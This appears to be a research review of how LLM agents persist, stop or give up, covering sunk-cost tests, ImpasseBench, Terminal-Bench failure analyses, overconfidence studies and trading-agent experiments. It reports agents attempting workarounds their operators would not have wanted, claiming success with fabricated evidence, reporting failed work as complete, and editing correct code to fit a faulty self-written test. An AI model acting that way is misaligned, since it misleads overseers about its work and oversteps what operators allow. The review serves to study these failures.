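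This is weaker evidence against self-justification than it seems. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the reported difference is zero, plus or minus 1.9 points, which is the margin Xiao and Yu's method gives when all 200 runs switch in both conditions. Opus 5 had switched in only 85% of runs when the searches appeared as tool calls, so turning them into notes seems to have removed the dead end's effect altogether. If so, changing whose dead end it was could not make much difference.

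The notes also left out most of the search results, giving only the query and one document number for each step. The effect may have vanished either because the text no longer looked like the agent's own actions or because it no longer contained the leads. A fairer test would keep the full tool calls and change only the statement about who made them.

Telling a model that some work is its own may also be a weak way to create ownership. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's tendency to keep a visible first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model, so ownership can matter in some settings. Even a convincing null result would not rule out a sunk-cost effect, since people sometimes persist with something because of what others have invested in it.

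A wrong answer in the context can mislead a model whether it appears to come from the model or the user. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spatial reasoning problems with a wrong answer already in the context. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply and 39% when the user suggested it. The source did seem to matter for opinions. On controversial claims, the models reversed their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own, compared with 18% when it came from the user.

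### Failed actions and error messages

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, studied actions that the environment rejects with an error message, which are much plainer failures than a fruitless search. They ran Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 20 turns. The model completed 40.1% of tasks when its record contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the record's text. This difference alone does not show that the record did harm, because harder tasks lead to both more errors and fewer successes.

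To isolate the effect of the record, Wang and colleagues paused runs a quarter or halfway through and continued them from the same point with different histories. They added one to three failed actions with error messages to some histories, and the same number of neutral turns of the same length to others. The simulated house and the number of turns left did not change. The table shows how many percentage points each addition lowered the success rate, compared with the unaltered history.

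| Turns added | Point in the run | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter | 4.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Half | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | A quarter | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Half | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | A quarter | 8.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Half | 8.8 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

Failed actions always caused a larger loss than neutral turns, and three repeats at the quarter point gave nearly the same results. But the extra loss from failure did not grow steadily as failures accumulated. The total loss grew mainly because the loss from adding text of any kind grew, and with three added turns this made up about two thirds of the total. If each failed step made an agent more committed, the extra loss from failure should account for most of the growth, although three steps may be too few to show this.

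Wang and colleagues found that removing the latest failed turn from the record raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These gains are harder to interpret, because deletion also shortens the text and they did not compare it with deleting neutral turns. The larger gain also comes from a different set of runs, those with at least two failures to delete. Some of those agents may have been stuck in a loop that the deletion broke.

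The experiment measured success, so it can't show whether the agents kept trying the same thing. Wang and colleagues do describe one run that fits this pattern, in which the agent picked up a bowl at a desk, tried an action that was not available, and then kept making invalid attempts.

### Training agents to fail less often

Wang and colleagues also trained models to make fewer failed actions. Usually in this kind of training, a model attempts the same task several times, and the training makes it more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If the score measures only success and every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from them.

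Their method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping, adds a second score, the share of the agent's actions that the environment could carry out. It subtracts the group average from each score and divides by the group's spread, which puts success and validity on the same scale. It then combines the two results, called advantages:

*A* = (1 − λ) × *A*success + λ × *A*valid

The weight λ was 0.17 in ALFWorld and 0.5 in the other two environments, which involved mathematics with a code interpreter and questions about charts. If two attempts both fail, but nine of ten actions were valid in one and five of ten in the other, their success scores are equal, so the training favours the one with more valid actions.

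Wang and colleagues tested two model sizes in each environment. Compared with training on success alone, the method raised accuracy by 3.3 to 10 points and cut the share of failure text in the record by 26.5% to 67.7%. The biggest improvement was for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, where accuracy rose from 31.2% to 41.2% and the share of failure text fell from 8.7% to 2.8%. Adding the validity score directly to the success reward raised accuracy in that setting to only 33.6%, and it increased the share of failure text in three of the six settings.

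The larger the reduction in failure text in a setting, the larger the gain in accuracy. Wang and colleagues see this as consistent with failure text harming later decisions. A simpler explanation is that agents that choose better actions fail less and succeed more. The insertion experiment suggests that the content of a few failures lowers accuracy by only two to four points, so a gain of ten points probably comes mostly from better actions. Inserting the same failures into the trained agents' histories would show whether training had also made them less sensitive to failure text.

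### Keeping a goal after a better one appears

Past work often still has value, in which case the agent has to decide whether it is worth enough to continue. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a fishing game that Eleanor Holton and colleagues had designed for people. The player has 300 rounds to fill as many nets as possible. Each round offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish, and the player chooses one kind. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another empties it. The amounts offered drift over time and sometimes jump.

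Suppose a player needs 33 animals to fill a net and already has 12 crabs in it. If crabs now come at 2 a round and octopuses at 6, finishing the crab net would take 11 rounds, but starting again with octopuses would take only 6, so the player should switch. With 27 crabs in the net, finishing would take 3 rounds, and the player should stay. The crabs bring the next point closer, so they are not a sunk cost, and the mistake is to give them too much weight.

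Molinaro and colleagues measured this with an indifference point. They calculated how much a player would gain by abandoning the current net, using a model that looks ahead through possible future offers. The indifference point is the gain at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch. It is 0 for a perfect player, positive for one who stays too long and negative for one who switches too soon.

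| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

People stayed too long, GPT-5 stayed even longer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B stayed about as long as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no row because it hardly ever switched. It kept the same animal throughout 30 of its 40 runs and switched only once in each of the other ten.

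Centaur made the opposite mistake, abandoning nets too readily and filling only about half as many as people did, even though its developers had trained it on psychology experiments to predict human choices. Molinaro and colleagues note that it often gave answers not among the options, so its switching may reflect general unreliability more than a tendency to cut losses. The match between Qwen3 32B and people could be misleading too, since Qwen3 filled fewer nets and chose worse alternatives. Gemini may have seen the published human data in training, and all of these models are now old.

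The main experiment contains a clearer case of sticking with failure. In each of 144 rounds, players chose one of six potions to brew, guessed its recipe and learned whether the guess was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people, but guessed correctly only 7% of the time. No potion had more than 24 possible recipes, so an agent that never repeated a failed recipe would have found the right one by its 24th attempt at that potion. Claude must therefore have kept repeating recipes that its own record showed had failed.

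It had no half-full net to protect, so overvaluing progress can't explain this. Claude also did much better, getting 45% correct, when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the same rules.

### Copying, distraction or sunk cost

An agent may stay on a failing path because of sunk costs, because it is copying the pattern of its earlier steps, or because the extra text distracts it and worsens its performance.

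Copying is plausible because language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, and an agent's record resembles a set of examples. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. They found that when a model wrote each part of a response, it drew disproportionately on the parts at the same position in its previous responses. We would expect this pattern if the model used its old answers as templates, although attention patterns alone can't prove that it does.

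Models also copy correct answers. Nam and colleagues gave models five coding problems and presented correct but unusual solutions as the models' own earlier replies. On three of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave the same solution in all 50 attempts. Without the earlier replies, it had given 13, 3 and 27 different solutions. Since the earlier solution was correct, the model had no failed investment to justify.

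*Breaking Contextual Inertia*, a 2026 paper on multi-turn conversations, reports that models stuck to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it was bad as when it was good.

Errors can spread even when there is no particular answer to copy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier totals with wrong ones. Comparing histories of the same length, models made more new mistakes at turn 100 when more of the earlier totals were wrong. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after a correct history but got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not get worse, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may help explain why Xiao and Yu saw such a large effect in Qwen3-Next, since they used a version without a reasoning mode.

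Models also get distracted. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites studies in which irrelevant sentences, or even added blank space, made models perform worse. Distraction probably explains most of the loss from three added turns in ALFWorld. It does not easily explain why two histories of the same length had such different effects on Qwen3-Next, unless text about the question distracts a model more than text about unrelated people.

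None of these experiments isolates a sunk-cost effect, because none changes the cost of the past work while keeping its text the same. Ten failed searches cost more than two, but they also give the model more to copy and more to read. The missing test would leave the record as it is and change only a stated price. For example, the prompt could say that each past search cost either one cent or $50, that the money is gone, and that future searches are free. Another version could put the same facts into a report of the same length that does not look like a series of actions. The three explanations predict different results:

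| Change to the record | Copying | Distraction | Sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price for the same past searches | No change | No change | Agent continues more often |
| Same facts in a report of equal length | Agent continues less often | No change | No change |
| Unrelated searches of equal length | Agent leaves the old trail | Performance stays just as poor | Agent leaves the old trail |

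The price would identify a sunk-cost effect only if it were arbitrary, perhaps drawn at random by a billing system that the prompt describes. Otherwise, an agent might assume that an expensive search was more promising. The experimenter would also need to record separately whether each agent continued, switched or stopped, because Xiao and Yu's measure combines continuing and stopping.

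## When agents continue too long and when they stop too soon

Continuing with a failing plan is a mistake only if the agent should have stopped, so studies of persistence need a standard for when an agent should stop.

### A stopping rule

An agent should make another attempt if

chance that the attempt succeeds × value of success > cost of the attempt

Past spending does not appear in this rule. Past failures still matter, because they change the chance of success.

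Suppose an agent is repairing a program. A working repair is worth $10 and each attempt costs $1.50. The agent starts with an 80% chance of being able to fix the fault at all, and if it can, each attempt has a 50% chance of working. After *n* failed attempts, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the agent can fix the fault = 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

The next attempt works half as often as that:

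| Failures so far | Chance the agent can fix the fault | Chance the next attempt works | Expected value of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | $4.00 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | $3.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | $2.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | $1.67 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | $1.00 |

The agent should stop after the fourth failure because another attempt would cost $1.50 and bring in $1.00 on average. The $6 it has already spent should not affect the decision. If it had spent nothing and only read about the same four failures in a colleague's log, it should not start.

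Looking one attempt ahead is enough here because every failure makes the next attempt less promising. Other work, such as reading ten files before making an edit, brings a benefit only at the end. The agent then has to compare the value of eventual success with the expected effort of the whole remaining plan. An agent can also learn whether to continue from a single observation, sooner than it would from repeated failures. If it can't write to the file that contains the fault, and only an administrator can change that, its chance of success is close to zero and it should ask for help.

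### Repair tasks that need outside help

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this last situation. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python code repositories and adds one of twelve faults to the agent's working environment. Six of the faults need outside help, such as a read-only disk or a missing package that the agent can't install. Three prevent testing but still allow a repair. Two clear after one or two failed calls, and in the twelfth the reported bug is already gone. An agent that asks for help at the first error will therefore fail some tasks, and one that never asks will fail others.

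For each lasting fault, Chen and colleagues wrote rules for when an agent has seen enough evidence. If an administrator owns the source files, the agent must have had a write refused and have either checked who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. If the connection to the environment is lost, the agent must have had three calls fail in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two. A program applied these rules to every run and marked the first step at which the agent had enough evidence.

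Chen and colleagues collected 19,371 trajectories from eight models, with a limit of 80 steps per run. When a task needed outside help, 98.6% of runs gathered sufficient evidence, on average by about step 7.5. Yet 33.5% went on to use all 80 steps. In runs that gathered sufficient evidence, agents then made about 39 more tool calls on average.

The table shows how much this varied between models. The second column is the share of tasks each model solved without any added fault. The other columns cover faults that need outside help, first with the basic tools and then with an added tool for requesting help.

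| Model | Solved without a fault | Used all its steps, basic tools | Used all its steps, help tool | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
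| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |

None of these models was close to the average of 33.5%. Four almost never ran out of steps, and two nearly always did. Coding skill doesn't explain the difference, because both the strongest and the weakest models stopped in time.

Some of the later calls may have been reasonable. The rules show what has gone wrong but not that every workaround would fail, and an agent may need a few calls to save its work. These reasons could justify the ten or eleven extra calls that the GPT-5.6 models averaged, but hardly the 66 that Haiku 4.5 averaged.

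Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 also persisted in different ways. After an early loss of connection, 79% of Kimi's later calls exactly repeated one it had made since the evidence became sufficient, compared with 6% of Haiku's. Kimi may have been copying its own earlier actions, but Haiku kept writing new requests to an environment that had stopped responding.

### A way to ask for help

With the basic tools, an agent could already end its run honestly by marking the task as finished and its repair as unverified. The added help tool let it hand the problem to a person, with a ticket describing the fault and the help it needed. Among pairs of runs that both gathered sufficient evidence, the share using all their steps fell from 34.0% with the basic tools to 6.7% with the help tool. In about 4% of these runs with the basic tools, agents also tried workarounds their operators would not have wanted, always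 after they had sufficient evidence. The help tool cut this to under 1%.

Agents gathered the evidence no faster with the tool, so it must have changed what they did once they had the evidence. But the tool came with an instruction to use it for lasting faults that the agent could not fix. Chen and colleagues did not test an instruction on its own, such as one telling agents to end with an unverified repair when something blocks them, so the tool's instruction may explain much of the change.

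The tool also led some agents to give up too soon. In ten of 816 runs with a temporary loss of connection, the agent asked for help although the connection would have returned after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra and one from Kimi, and all ten ended without a repair. Terra gave up in nine of the 15 runs in which the first failed call came from the file editor, and in none of the 87 in which it came from the command line. The agent carried on in 14 of the Terra and Kimi runs in which the editor failed first, and eight of those runs produced a repair that passed the tests.

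Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the help tool, so Chen and colleagues built a monitoring program that detects telling combinations of errors, such as a refused write and a refused permission change on the same file. When the monitor finds one, it adds a reminder to the agent's context that lists the errors and suggests that the agent review what it can still do. It also offers a partly completed ticket. The researchers tested the monitor on 102 new tasks, and this time a script removed the fault once the agent asked for help. With the monitor, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs, and completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%.

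This model almost never used all its steps, so the monitor had little over-persistence to correct. The model's main fault was ending the run without asking for help that would have let it finish. The gain in repairs also depends on somebody fixing the environment promptly, as the script did.

GPT-5.6 Terra judged that 74% of the help tickets from the main experiment contained enough information for the recipient to act on. Most of the others didn't explain what the agent had already done and tested. Terra wasn't told which model had written each ticket, but it rated its own highest, at 92%, so an independent judge would be more convincing.

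### Why over-persistence is not yet a sunk-cost effect

The agents in ImpasseBench continued too long, but Chen and colleagues did not vary the amount of past effort, so their results can't show a sunk-cost effect. The agents had also invested little by the time they had enough evidence to stop, usually seven or eight steps out of 80. Their investment grew afterwards, but something other than sunk costs must have kept them going at first.

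Agents may continue too long because their training rewards finished tasks. Chen and colleagues favour this explanation but did not test it. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that a longer training horizon made an agent persist more, whether that helped or did harm. Agents may also continue because they have no clearly acceptable way to leave a task unfinished. The help tool gave them one and removed most of the over-persistence without changing what they had already spent. This doesn't rule out a sunk-cost effect, since people who are reluctant to admit wasting effort may also welcome a respectable way out.

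ImpasseBench allows one rough comparison, between runs in which the agent lost its connection near the start and runs in which this happened only after it had edited the source code. A sunk-cost effect should make stopping harder after a late loss, because the agent has more work to abandon. With the basic tools, agents ended their runs as the benchmark required 74.5% of the time after an early loss and 78.8% after a late one. But an agent that has already written a repair also has something to submit, which makes stopping easier.

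### What agents do once a run is lost

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three agent programs. For every run, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered. In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, but the median run lasted 27 steps.

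Zhao and colleagues then classified each run by what the agent mostly did after that point. The third column shows each behaviour's share of all the steps agents took after their runs were lost.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
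| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

In 82% of the runs, the agent continued after the run could no longer succeed. The annotators chose this point of no return in hindsight, with the whole run in front of them, so the figure doesn't by itself show severe over-persistence. In one case, a command to enter a project folder failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. The run was lost at step 6, but no error appeared until step 23, so the agent had no visible reason to stop before then.

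Zhao and colleagues also measured how hard it is to recognise a lost run early. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each could no longer succeed. It identified at most 28.8% of the lost runs, even when it could see the main requirements of the task. If a separate model misses most failures when asked to look for them, many agents that continue are probably simply misjudging their chances.

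The evidence is stronger for a fault in how agents responded to visible errors. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. Agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs before the point of no return. The annotators could see how each run ended, which may have influenced what they counted as a response, but the gap is large.

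Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends on a repair, because successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. Those medians don't establish where the limit should be, because the stopping rule depends on the chance that an agent will still recover after, say, 12 steps without success. If hard but solvable problems often take 15 steps, an agent limited to 12 would abandon them shortly before solving them.

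### Repeating an action and giving up

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, compared a persistent model with one that gave up readily. The two openly released models, called E and F, attempted security puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string. Both had a tool for giving up.

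Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three turns in a row in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 12.4% for Model F. It repeated nearly the same wording in its reasoning on consecutive turns in 55.3% of its runs, compared with 3.6% for Model F. Model E gave up in fewer than 10% of its failed runs, while Model F gave up in about 40%.

On the harder of two sets of puzzles, about 81% of E's failed runs ended only because they reached the token limit, the maximum amount of text a run may use. Doubling that limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, so by the stopping rule the extra attempts had almost no value.

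Yet Model E did better overall, succeeding in 67.5% of its attempts at the easier puzzles, compared with 56.5% for Model F. Model F solved 45 of those 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others, so it probably abandoned some that it could have solved. A low rate of repetition is therefore not enough to show that an agent stops at the right time.

Repetition also does not reliably show that an agent is trying to continue. In one run, Model E said it was giving up because the system was not responding, then repeated this on the next turn. It was stuck in a loop even though it had already said it would stop.

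### Stopping with time left

On longer projects, agents often stop too soon. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine recent models 69 software projects of 5 to 15 requests each. One project asks for a Lua 5.1 interpreter and then for upgrades through version 5.5. The agent gets two to four hours to work on each request and builds on the code it wrote for earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it met every request in a project in only 18.5% of its runs.

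Agents seldom failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed requests came within five minutes of the time limit. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify a sample of 2,157 final reports without seeing which model wrote them or whether the work passed. In 52% of failed requests, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it named a specific failing test or missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents cited the time limit in 3%, and the remaining 19% had no final report.

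An agent's report that it had finished the work was weak evidence that it had. Work reported as complete still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all requests. Reports from Opus 5.5 were more useful, since its work failed 26% of the time after it reported completion and 43% of the time overall.

Agents mostly stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. A test that an agent writes will repeat any misreading of the instructions already in its code. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test with two arguments in the wrong order and then changed correct code to match it. In another, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw an invalid value where the documentation required a zero. It used the code inherited from the previous release as a kind of anchor, accepted the value because that code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

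These results don't show that more work would have helped. Successful and failed sessions by the same model on the same request lasted about equally long. Some agents may have correctly judged that they could not fix the remaining faults, although with an hour unused they seemingly had little to lose by trying again. Zeng and colleagues could test this by returning unfinished work to the agents and measuring how often they fixed it.

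On shorter tasks, agents often keep working after they have succeeded. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the official tests on each version. In successful runs by two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the code was correct, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Across the wider study, agents spent about half to two thirds of these extra steps on checks. In 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct repair, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version.

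Most of the checking was probably sensible. The agents could not see the official tests, and Qwen3-Coder solved only 43.8% of the tasks in one set, so it had good reason to check its repairs. The steps after the first correct version are an upper limit on the waste, because an agent could avoid all of them only if it had the test results in advance.

### Whether one error explains both

Poor judgement of progress could make agents both continue too long and stop too soon. Let *q* be the chance that the present work is already correct. If it isn't, let *r* be the chance that a further round of work will put it right. With *V* for the value of success and *c* for the cost of the round, and ignoring the risk of breaking correct work, the agent should continue if

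(1 − *q*) × *r* × *V* > *c*

An agent that overestimates *r* will continue too long, and one that overestimates *q* will stop too soon. Both errors are forms of optimism.

Models tend to overestimate *q*. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models judge finished fixes for 100 difficult software problems. GPT-5.2 Codex gave fixes by another copy of itself an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

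An error of this size can reverse the decision. Suppose success is worth $10, another round costs $1 and *r* is 0.3. At the true *q* of 35%, another round is worth 0.65 × 0.3 × $10 = $1.95, so the agent should continue. At 73%, another round seems worth only $0.81, so the agent stops.

Agents also seem to overestimate their chances of finishing. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models and replayed them to the same models one turn at a time. At each turn, the model estimated how much more budget it would need or declared the task impossible. In runs that failed, the models still put the chance of finishing above 70% after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last fifth.

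Lin and colleagues found that stopping as soon as a model declares a task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose half of all runs fail, and stopping early saves 40% of the cost of a failed run but lowers the success rate by 3 points. The average saving is then 20% of the cost of a run, so it is better to let the agents continue if a success is worth more than about seven times the cost of a run.

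Agents can also be too pessimistic. Kaddour and colleagues had models estimate the chance of success while a repair was in progress. The estimates usually fell as the work went on, but they fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Three quarters of the way through, Opus 4.5 gave an average chance of 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. An agent that quit whenever its confidence dropped would therefore abandon runs that would have succeeded along with runs that would have failed. Making agents less confident would not help them decide which runs to stop.

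*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident but better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Predicting the final outcome may also be a different skill from judging current progress. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tested agents on embodied tasks, forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate during a run, while judgements of current progress became more biased.

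Poor judgement could explain why agents reported 52% of failed requests as complete, and why the agents that spent 21 steps repairing the wrong problem kept going. It explains the 26% with known faults less well, because those agents had recognised that the work was incomplete. They may have seen little chance of fixing it, or they may have learned to end with a report after a certain amount of work. Fabricated evidence of success is also hard to explain as a mistake about progress.

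The same behaviour may produce both errors. An agent that does a moderate amount of work whatever the evidence will continue too long when a disk is read-only and stop too soon when a project needs three more hours. The similar length of successful and failed sessions in Multi-step SWE fits this explanation, but it can't explain the large differences between models in ImpasseBench. ImpasseBench measured both errors in the same eight models, but Chen and colleagues did not ask the agents to estimate their chances of success. An experiment could test whether poor judgement causes both errors by recording an agent's estimates of *q* and *r* before each round of work and checking whether its decision to stop follows from them.

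Agents could also stop at better times without getting better at judging their own progress. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that an agent submit evidence that it has finished, and that a separate program check this evidence before the run can end. This would catch many false reports of completion, provided someone has specified what counts as evidence. To avoid continuing too long, the agent still needs an accepted way to report that it cannot finish.

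## Whether trading agents sell winners and hold losers

When people decide whether to sell a share, the price they paid often influences them. Experiments on trading agents have given conflicting results. In some, agents sold shares that had gained and kept shares that had lost, while in another they sold the losing ones.

### Measuring the disposition effect

Odean's measure compares the share of gains that an investor sells with the share of losses:

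disposition effect = gains sold ÷ (gains sold + gains kept) − losses sold ÷ (losses sold + losses kept)

Suppose an investor has 100 chances to sell a share at a gain and 100 chances to sell one at a loss. If the investor takes 30 of the gains and 15 of the losses, the measure is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. Zero means no disposition effect, and a negative number means the investor sells losing shares more readily. The brokerage customers Odean studied scored 0.148 − 0.098 = 0.05.

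The measure includes the shares an investor kept, which were missing from Shefrin and Statman's records. In a rising market, an investor might hold 90 stocks at a gain and 10 at a loss, and sell 9 of the winners and 1 of the losers. Nine of the ten sales are gains, but the investor has sold 10% of each group, so the measure is zero.

Some researchers divide the two shares instead of subtracting them. A ratio of 1 then means no effect. The ratio is about 1.5 for the customers in Odean's study and 2 for the investor who sold 30 gains and 15 losses.

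The size of the disposition effect in human investors also varies with circumstances. *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) reviews studies in which the effect fell by about 35% when investors' trades were public, and was much weaker when the whole portfolio showed a gain.

### A market for a share worth 14

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested for the disposition effect in simulated markets where every trader was a language model agent. They used fourteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Some markets had 20 agents running the same model, and others had 12 agents running each of two models.

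Each market ran for three practice periods and then 20 real ones. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. After the last period, the experimenters bought back every share for 14.

These rules fix the value of a share. At the start of the last period, it is worth the average dividend of 0.7 plus the final 14, discounted by one period's interest:

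(0.7 + 14) ÷ 1.05 = 14

The same calculation gives 14 for every earlier period, and the prompt told the agents so.

In each period, agents wrote plans and lessons for their future selves, forecast the price up to ten periods ahead, and submitted orders to buy or sell. All trades then took place at the single price at which the most shares could change hands. Agents could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own.

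Ouyang and Sui treated an agent's initial shares as bought at 14 and updated its average purchase price whenever it bought more. An agent that started with four shares and bought two more at 20 would have an average of (4 × 14 + 2 × 20) ÷ 6 = 16. Sales left the average unchanged. An agent had a gain if the previous period's price was above its average purchase price. It counted as a seller if it offered to sell more shares than it offered to buy.

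The table shows how much more often agents sold when they had a gain. The estimates come from regressions with different adjustments, run on more than 60,000 decisions.

| Adjusted for | Increase in selling with a gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Agent | 5.0 |
| Agent, period and market run | 3.9 |
| Agent and price forecasts | 1.6 |
| Agent, period, market run and price forecasts | 3.3 |

All four estimates are statistically significant, though the estimate of 1.6 is only barely so. They rest on a different comparison from Odean's 5 points, although they look similar. Odean's investors could choose between winning and losing shares on the same day. These agents traded only one kind of share, and the regressions adjust for each agent's usual rate of selling, so the estimates largely compare the same agent at different times, when the price also differed.

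The definition of a seller is also loose. It counts orders, not completed trades, so an offer to sell at a price nobody would pay still counts. An agent that usually places both buy and sell orders can be classed as a seller just by placing fewer buy orders.

### A gain or an overpriced share

An agent that never buys keeps its assigned purchase price of 14. It has a gain exactly when the market price is above 14, which is also when the share costs more than it is worth. Selling is then usually the right decision. Other purchase prices separate a disposition effect from sensible selling:

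| Average purchase price | Current price | Gain or loss | Best action for a share worth 14 | Action under a disposition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | Gain | Sell | Sell |
| 14 | 12 | Loss | Keep | Keep |
| 20 | 18 | Loss | Sell | Keep |
| 10 | 12 | Gain | Keep | Sell |

We can tell which explanation is right only from the agents that paid 20 or 10. The data probably contain many such cases, since an agent that paid an average of 16 has a loss when the price is 15, even though the share is overpriced. But the regressions mix these cases with the ambiguous ones.

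Sensible selling is the more plausible explanation because the prompt gives the value of 14 and lists recent trades but never shows the average purchase price. An agent would have to calculate that price and keep it in its own notes before it could react to it.

The one good reason to keep an overpriced share is the hope of selling it later for more, so Ouyang and Sui adjusted for the agents' price forecasts. Agents that expected higher prices did sell less. In the simpler regression, the adjustment removed about two thirds of the effect of a gain on selling, but in the fuller one it reduced the effect only from 3.9 to 3.3 points. The agents' stated forecasts therefore don't account for most of the extra selling.

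But adjusting for forecasts does not adjust for overpricing. Suppose an agent expects the price to stay the same. At a price of 14, the average dividend gives a return of 0.7 ÷ 14 = 5%, the same as cash. At 20, it gives only 3.5%, so the agent should sell, even though the expected price change is zero in both cases. The adjustment also averages forecasts for different dates. An agent that expects a price of 20 in two periods and 14 in ten should wait briefly and then sell, but averaging the forecasts loses this timing.

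A model's stated beliefs may also leave out part of what drives its choices. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky investment. Positive images raised risky choices by 16.8 points but hardly changed the models' stated probability that the risky investment was good. So an effect that remains after adjusting for forecasts could come from the purchase price or from something else in the context, such as a recent run of rising prices.

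A better test using the same data would compare agents within a single period of a single market, where they all face the same price, dividends and time remaining but have paid different amounts. This would show whether agents with gains sell more. The regressions instead adjust for the period and the market run separately, which removes what is typical of period five across all markets but not the price in period five of a particular market.

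Even this comparison could mislead, because agents that paid 20 may have been more optimistic from the start and may keep their shares for that reason. Assigning purchase prices at random would solve the problem.

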